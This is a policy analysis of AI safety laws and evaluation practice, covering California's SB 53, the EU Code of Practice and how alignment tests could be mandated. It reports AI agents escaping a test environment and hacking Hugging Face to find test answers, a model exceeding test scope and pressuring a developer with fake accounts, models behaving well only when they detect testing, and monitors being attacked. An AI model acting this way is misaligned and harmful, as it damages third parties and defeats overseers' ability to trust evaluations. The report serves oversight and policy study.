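Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods, and they moved in opposite directions. The overall rise partly reflects which companies revised their frameworks in 2026. The evidence supports the conclusion that companies still gave vague accounts of changes after they had a duty to justify them, but not that the duty made disclosure worse.

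Across twelve revisions, including four that xAI made without giving any account of the changes, 75% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and when these are counted, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Developers did not disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

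The study has other limits. Language models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an announcement was clear or vague. The 64% also excludes five Anthropic revisions that came with a marked-up text showing every change. Zhu studied promises rather than tests, and a company may keep running a test it no longer promises to run.

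SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what it revised. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. This would let outsiders notice when a developer no longer had to run a test, though it would not add any tests.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a high-risk model. OpenAI's system card states that the company treated the model as high-risk without "definitive evidence" that it met the threshold.

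Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The group read the framework as requiring additional safeguards against misalignment for any model with a high cybersecurity rating. Examples of misalignment include a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

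OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the meaning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it depends on measuring long-range autonomy, which the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to do, though it was developing better methods. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

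OpenAI handled the two uncertainties differently. It adopted the safeguards as a precaution although it lacked definitive evidence that the model was a serious cybersecurity risk. It also lacked a definitive test of autonomy, but it relied on the proxies and left the safeguards out. The company may have had good technical reasons, since indirect tests can be informative. But SB 53 did not require it to take the more cautious view or to build a better test before release.

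The dispute could in principle encourage measurement, because a convincing test of autonomy would help OpenAI defend its position, but rewriting the ambiguous sentence would be easier. The Attorney General could also challenge OpenAI's reading in court. The law's good-faith exception would be of limited help to the company, because it protects statements about compliance, and failing to follow the framework is a separate violation.

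The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considered the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models used widely inside the company.

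### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

That same month, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

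The state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, as Pho found. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents can therefore break into another company's servers without the developer having to report it.

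California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

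If these figures are right and count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had disclosed no more than about a third of the cases it had recorded. Investigators learned this by asking the company, after SB 53's reporting duties had not covered the attack. A broader duty to report such incidents could reveal many of them without any new measurement.

The complaint also describes a failure to measure. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. A duty to report known incidents would not have revealed this attack sooner.

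*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. This would be a measurement requirement. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. The head of one AI company noted that the change would raise costs for smaller competitors, but he thought the protections might still be necessary.

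The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53, so the lawsuit is not a straightforward test of SB 53. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the competition law by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No fine under SB 53 appears to have followed either this incident or the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

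OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Some of that work may well be new measurement, but the attack and the investigation are more obvious causes of it than a disclosure law that did not cover the incident.

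### The argument that SB 53 generates evidence

The most developed defence of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The paper argues that policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but that waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

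For example, a legislator who reads four developers' frameworks can see which tests they share and require those tests in a later law. Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, which makes their promises more reliable than voluntary ones. On this view, SB 53 can be worthwhile even if it leads to few new tests.

The argument is weaker on verification. SB 53 lets the state receive documents, review incident reports and sue, but it does not set up routine inspections or require an outside evaluator to repeat a developer's tests. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties, but it decides how much they do. ARI, an advocacy group, makes this point in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by quoting the report behind SB 53. That report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited tobacco companies, which distorted public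 understanding despite the available evidence.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their group is knowledgeable but not entirely detached; one writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and one adviser now works at OpenAI.

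More evidence should come from two reports that the state must publish each year from January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will report on what whistleblowers have submitted. Both reports will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

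## The EU Code of Practice: a commitment to run evaluations

California lets each large developer decide what to test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must evaluate. One of the four, harmful manipulation, was missing from most leading developers' safety frameworks when the Code came out, so it is a good test of whether naming a risk leads companies to measure it.

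### What the Act requires

Besides the summary of training content, Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model, give information about it to companies that build products on it, and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to document them or inform those companies unless the models pose systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security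 Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

As with the training-content summary, enforcement was set to begin on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect for new models. From that date, the Commission can demand information from a provider or recall a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

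Article 55 does not specify which tests a provider should run. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe this as a practical problem, because the law gives providers a loose set of risks but not the evaluations that would provide meaningful evidence about them. The Code only partly solves this problem.

### A form to fill in and risks to evaluate

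The Model Documentation Form in the Code's transparency chapter covers the model's name, version, release date, licence, architecture, intended uses, training method, data, and use of energy and computing power. Signatories keep the form for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request, but don't have to publish it. A company can complete most of the form from records it already has.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it is much more demanding. Signatories must look for systemic risks of their own models, but they must also include four that the Code specifies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these four a "mandatory floor":

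- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The drafters disagreed about how long this list should be. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes tension between those who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. The final list mostly reflects the first view. Discrimination and privacy appear in the Code only as examples for a company to consider, so signatories have a much weaker duty to test for bias than for hacking ability.

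Signatories commit to run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each risk they identify. A signatory therefore can't comply by writing that it has no results on manipulation.

### How good the evaluation has to be

The Code sets standards for the tests but doesn't name specific tests. The results must be accurate in the test setting, reproducible, and a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside that setting. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. They should have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

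Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code's approach is almost the reverse of New York City's rules for hiring software, which fix the formula but give auditors a lot of freedom over the data. Suppose one signatory tests manipulation by having thousands of people talk to its model, while another has its model play a persuasion game against a second AI. Both have run an evaluation, and the AI Office has to decide whether the cheaper test, the game between AIs, is good enough. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so a strong test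 published by one company could raise the standard for the rest.

Signatories also don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so a company that had already tested for all four risks could meet part of the commitment by reusing its existing results.

Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report, although the Office can let it send most of the report up to 15 business days late. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, a description of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months.

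### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have to comply with the Act. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) notes that the Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. Meta might therefore have to justify not testing for manipulation, even though it never promised to.

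### Manipulation tests before and after July 2025

Some developers had studied persuasion before the Code. OpenAI tracked it as a danger under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. The company's tests included MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into handing over money. Anthropic published a study in April 2024 that measured how much arguments written by its models changed people's opinions.

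Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy set no threshold for persuasion because the company said it did not yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk in other ways, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI made this change despite the prospect of a commitment under the Code, whose third draft had named harmful manipulation a month earlier. The company may have continued to run persuasion tests outside the framework.

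Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A few weeks after signing the safety chapter, xAI published its August 2025 model card for Grok 4. The card included MakeMeSay, a public OpenAI test in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. This may have been a new measurement for xAI, but using an existing test took less work than building one.

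Google made the clearest change, adding harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). On September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company told Axios that it had developed a new suite of evaluations for this risk (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). It published results for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept the category.

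### Google's experiment with 10,101 people

Google explained its method more fully the following March in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran nine studies covering public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read cards that argued for one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and the model had secret instructions to promote one side. For half of this group, the instructions also included using manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

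The researchers compared the groups using odds ratios. As a hypothetical example, if 40 of 100 people changed sides after talking to the model, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 25 of 100 did after reading the cards, the odds would be 25 to 75, or 0.33. The odds ratio would be 0.67 ÷ 0.33, or 2.

The model was generally more persuasive than the cards on investment and, to a lesser extent, on policy. The health results were mixed. Participants who talked to the model without the manipulative instructions were less likely than those who read the cards to become more convinced of their existing view.

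In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. But the model often changed no more minds with the instruction than without it, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A developer that only counted manipulative sentences would therefore have a poor idea of its model's influence.

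The experiment also can't easily distinguish manipulation from good arguments, because a participant who changed sides may have heard a sound reason to do so. It tested conversations with individuals, while the Code covers manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly address manipulation of whole societies and did not test whether people could use the model to write material for an influence campaign. They also could not ethically cause participants real harm.

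Companies may be able to learn more from how people use a model after its release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office presented this kind of monitoring to signatories in July 2026.

### Whether the Code led Google to test

Within about two months of signing the Code, Google added a risk to its framework with the same name as one in the Code. The timing suggests that the Code influenced this change. Akbulut and colleagues also discuss the Code's definition of manipulation.

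But Google had worked on the subject earlier. Some of the same researchers had published a classification of manipulative tactics in April 2024, and they used it in the new study. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had also tested how well earlier Gemini models could persuade and deceive human participants, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Google attributed the new framework partly to lessons from earlier versions and to evolving best practice.

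The choice of countries is another reason for doubt, because the Code is about risks to the EU market and none of the three is in the EU. Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers warn against assuming that findings from one place apply elsewhere. A study designed mainly to satisfy the AI Office would probably have included at least one member state.

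The Gemini 3 Pro results are new data, but Google might have collected them without the Code. The Code more plausibly influenced the decision to make manipulation a standing category in the framework, which gives Google a reason to test later models too. However, Google DeepMind (2026) calls the category "exploratory".

### A named risk without a settled test

Other signatories will find few ready-made tests for some of the four risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined six public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. They first checked a language model's judgement against experts' on a sample of 597 questions. They then used the model to sort 194,955 questions by the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code, and their own experts decided which of these abilities and tendencies were relevant to each risk.

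| Risk | Questions counted as relevant | Share of all questions | Questions on a central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

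About 94% of manipulation's apparently excellent coverage comes from questions on bias and hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Many of those are ordinary exam questions, because the study treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Exam scores don't measure how manipulative a model is. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern manipulation itself.

The figure for loss of control is also too high. Of the 844 questions counted, 813 are about misalignment with human intentions, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories.

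These numbers don't cover everything developers test. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that their own review found OpenAI and Anthropic using. They also counted 115,700 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that has only about 15,900. The extra questions probably come from a training set distributed with the exam, which developers don't normally use for testing. Google and Anthropic had private tests for oversight evasion by AI models by the end of 2025. The study better supports its conclusion that a company can't meet the Code's commitments just by running popular benchmarks.

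*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed specialised tests and reached a similar view. It describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature, but testing for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. For manipulation, it cites MakeMePay and tests involving simulated fraud, along with benchmarks for toxic language and false beliefs. It calls for public funding or other incentives to develop better tests. Vanschoren thanks Laura Weidinger, a senior researcher on Google's manipulation study, for discussions about the state of the field, so ideas may have passed in both directions between Google's researchers and the EU.

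By September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues had sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four risks and run them on 18 models. Seven of the nine developers they compared scored lowest on manipulation. The test itself may be part of the reason. The researchers reworded the questions and placed them in realistic scenarios. A person who checked a sample judged that 83% of the new versions still tested the same harm, but the rate was lowest for manipulation. A low manipulation score could therefore mean that a model is manipulative or that the rewritten questions test something else.

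Setting a limit is also difficult without a good test. The Code requires companies to divide each of the four risks into measurable levels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a template for this kind of document. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) always includes manipulation but warns that its sample levels "do not always describe how each tier is measured or measurable". A developer that copied the template would name manipulation as a risk but would still have to work out how to measure it.

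### What outsiders can see

The AI Office receives the full Model Report, but the public may get much less. Signatories must publish a summary only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier model.

A signatory may have tested for manipulation and sent the results to the EU even if its system card does not mention the subject. Comparing system cards from before and after July 2025 could therefore miss new measurements that the Code produced. Published results can also be incomplete. Google's 2026 paper added figures on how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics, which the company had not included in its release documents.

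In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can rarely judge an evaluation from public information, because it seldom gives the exact test conditions or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. They recommend independent auditors with access to confidential information. Some of them work for organisations that conduct or promote such assessments, but their complaint is consistent with Reuel and colleagues' finding that public reporting is thin.

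The Code allows for some independent evidence. Signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't punish these evaluators for publishing what they find, and can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. With this access, an outside team could run a manipulation test and publish the results, even if the developer keeps its own results confidential.

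The AI Office is in the best position to know whether the Code has led to new tests, because it can compare all the signatories' reports. But signatories don't have to state in a Model Report when they first planned or ran each test, so the Office would have to ask them.

### A specification to test against

The Model Report must also describe how the company intends its model to behave. The description must include the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise principles and instructions when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse to help, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

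Writing down how a model should behave is documentation, but it also makes an alignment evaluation much easier to interpret. Suppose the specification says that the model must never hide its purpose from a user. Testers could run 200 simulated conversations in which hiding it would help the model complete a task. If the model hid its purpose in 12 of them, it broke its developer's rule 6% of the time. Without the written rule, the developer could reply that the model was behaving as intended.

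The Code does not specify how detailed the principles should be. An early version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asked for responses that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which gives a tester little specific behavior to check. Chan points out that this version also had no principles on how independently the model should act, although this matters for loss of control. Chan argues that the Code requires enough detail for the AI Office to judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks, but this is one researcher's interpretation, and the Office may accept less detail.

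Conflicts between principles are harder to cover. Thirty principles form 435 pairs, and a developer can't reasonably explain how to resolve each one. Chan would require an explanation only for conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, such as the conflict between being honest and withholding instructions for a bomb. These conflicts also suit evaluations, because once the developer has stated how the model should resolve one, others can test whether it does.

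OpenAI and Anthropic had published specifications before the Code, so much of this section of their reports could repeat existing material. But the specification can still lead to new tests if the AI Office asks for evidence that a model follows it. A stated intention can also lead to action. For example, in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model flattered users excessively, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

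## What a requirement to run alignment evaluations would have to specify

The EU Code commits its signatories to evaluate the risk of loss of control but lets them choose the tests. To ensure that developers check whether their models deceive people or sabotage work, a lawmaker would have to specify much more, including how many trials a test needs, which version of the model to use and who can read the results. This is hard because researchers still disagree about how well any alignment evaluation predicts how a model will behave in real use.

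### How developers test for misalignment

The method that takes the fewest resources is a benchmark. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mentions MASK, which tests for deception, and HarmBench, which tests whether jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeed. A benchmark yields a rate, such as the share of questions on which the model lied. Developers can easily repeat a benchmark and use it to compare models, but they can also train a model to do well on it.

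In a behavioural audit, testers probe the model over many turns of conversation, often using a second AI to play the user. This produces transcripts as well as scores, so a person can read what the model did. Testers can also stage a scenario in which misbehaving would help the model, such as one where it could sabotage a task unnoticed, and count how often it misbehaves.

A recent count of this kind came from a test meant to measure hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that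 affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. A tester who recorded only whether the model found the data would have missed the misbehaviour.

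Developers can also search records of what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, the company noticed some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no further cases as serious. Preparing records for METR had led to a much larger measurement, although no law required it.

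### What METR accepted and what it found inadequate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Alignment tests were only part of the case. For example, Anthropic argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on its alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models, and how it had trained the new ones.

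Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

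The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Even so, it shows why a law should require more than a conclusion. If the law only required a developer to state whether the risk was low, the developer could have said yes, and METR would have agreed, even though the alignment tests had not established much. The conclusion that risk is low also becomes less secure as models become more capable.

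METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development (R&D). After getting much more access, METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

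### From the test to real use

Published research has similar weaknesses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a model's ability to copy itself. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold in real deployment (external validity). No study rated high on external validity.

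The review concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and does not mean that the risk is small. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The incidents of 2026, in which models attacked real systems, supply some of the realism that the earlier studies lacked. But Uuk and colleagues warn that for the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test responsibly. A law that required "realistic" tests without qualification could therefore require tests that would be irresponsible to run.

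Models can also recognise some tests and behave well only because they are being tested, which makes a good score less reassuring. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may do this more than Anthropic believes. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in similar tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. A model that believes it is being tested may also behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its transcripts, testers had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

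### One duty in three wordings

Suppose a legislature wants to know whether models sabotage the code they are asked to write. It could word the duty in three ways.

| Wording of the duty | What a reluctant developer could file |
|---|---|
| "Report the results of any tests for sabotage." | "We have no results to report." |
| "State whether you tested for sabotage and, if not, why not." | "We did not test, because there is no settled method." |
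| "Before release, run at least 3,000 trials of the specified sabotage test on the release version, and report the number of failures." | A true count, from a model trained to pass that test |

Under the mildest wording of the requirement, a developer that has never run an alignment evaluation can comply without running one. A developer that has run five might describe four of them as internal research and report only the one with the most favorable results.

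The requirement to explain is harder to ignore, but the excuse in the table is reasonable. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable models would try to subvert human control. A developer could also answer "yes" after 30 easy trials, because the law would not define a test.

Only the last wording requires a developer that has no result to run the test. Even a developer that already tests for sabotage would probably need new runs to match the specification. A developer can still exploit whatever the specification leaves open. If the law does not say how hard the tasks must be, the developer can choose tasks so short that the model has little opportunity to sabotage them. New York's rules for hiring software left a similar gap about which data to use.

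### What "no failures observed" can mean

The number of trials matters as much as the choice of test. If a model fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

Higher failure rates are still possible, but a clean result would then have been less than 5% likely.

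| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A developer could truthfully report "no failures observed" in every row. One failure in 3,000 trials looks worse than none in 30, but it is much stronger evidence of safety, with an upper bound of about 0.16% on the failure rate.

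A lawmaker can also set the number of trials based on the highest failure rate they would tolerate. If a model fails once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A rate that is acceptable for a minor fault, such as flattering users, may be far too high for a serious one, such as a model disabling its own monitoring.

The formula assumes that trials are independent. If a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model tends to behave the same way in every run of a scenario, the 3,000 trials contain little more information than 30. The law would therefore need to set a minimum number of distinct scenarios as well as a number of trials.

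The trials must also resemble real use. A model that detects every test, and never misbehaves when it does, will pass all its trials, whether there are 30 or 3,000. The calculation would then give a precise bound on the model's behaviour in tests that doesn't apply to how it behaves for customers.

### Registering tests and reporting the abandoned ones

A developer can also get a clean result by repeating the evaluation. If a model sabotages 5% of tasks, a batch of 30 trials has a 21% chance of showing no failures. A developer that runs ten batches has a 91% chance of getting at least one clean batch, which it can publish as "no failures in 30 trials".

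Registration would make selective reporting visible, as it does in clinical trials. Before running a test, the developer would record the scenarios, the number of trials, the scoring rule and the model version. If the register listed ten entries for the same test but the developer published only one result, readers could ask what happened to the other nine. To avoid giving away the test, the developer could file the scenarios with a regulator and publish only the date, the subject and the number of trials.

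Developers sometimes have good reasons to abandon a test. They may discover, for example, that a supposedly closed test environment is connected to the internet, or that the scoring software counts refusals as sabotage. The law could let them stop but require them to report how many trials they had completed, how many had failed and why they stopped, so that they couldn't simply abandon every test that began badly.

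Registration suits tests that developers offer as evidence for a release better than it suits exploratory work. Cotra wants investigators to come up with hypotheses about risk and creative ways to test them, and they cannot fully plan that work in advance. A law could exempt such work from registration and still require developers to report any serious failure it uncovers.

### Which model, and who tests it

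Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Developers use powerful models internally long before they sell them, so a misaligned model could do damage without ever reaching a customer, and a test "before release" would come too late to prevent it. The law could require a test before a model begins substantial work inside the company, and another after each major change.

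It would also need to specify the test conditions. A model can do more with a web browser, and with more computing power for each task it may find better ways around a safeguard. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI, criticises evaluations that use only a fraction of the computing power available in real deployment. Tests with safeguards on measure something different from tests with them off, so developers should report which they ran.

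A first-party tester knows the system well but has an interest in the result. A third-party tester may be more independent but have too little access to test the system well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to solve this problem by letting outside evaluators work inside a company. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

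Both visits would satisfy a law that required only "independent evaluation". Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring the developer to explain any refusal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Illinois already requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks compliance with the state's law rather than running alignment tests.

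### Who sees the full record

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. In the following month's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

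Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to redact. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that other companies could try the same methods, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could tell which evaluators were thorough and which were too friendly.

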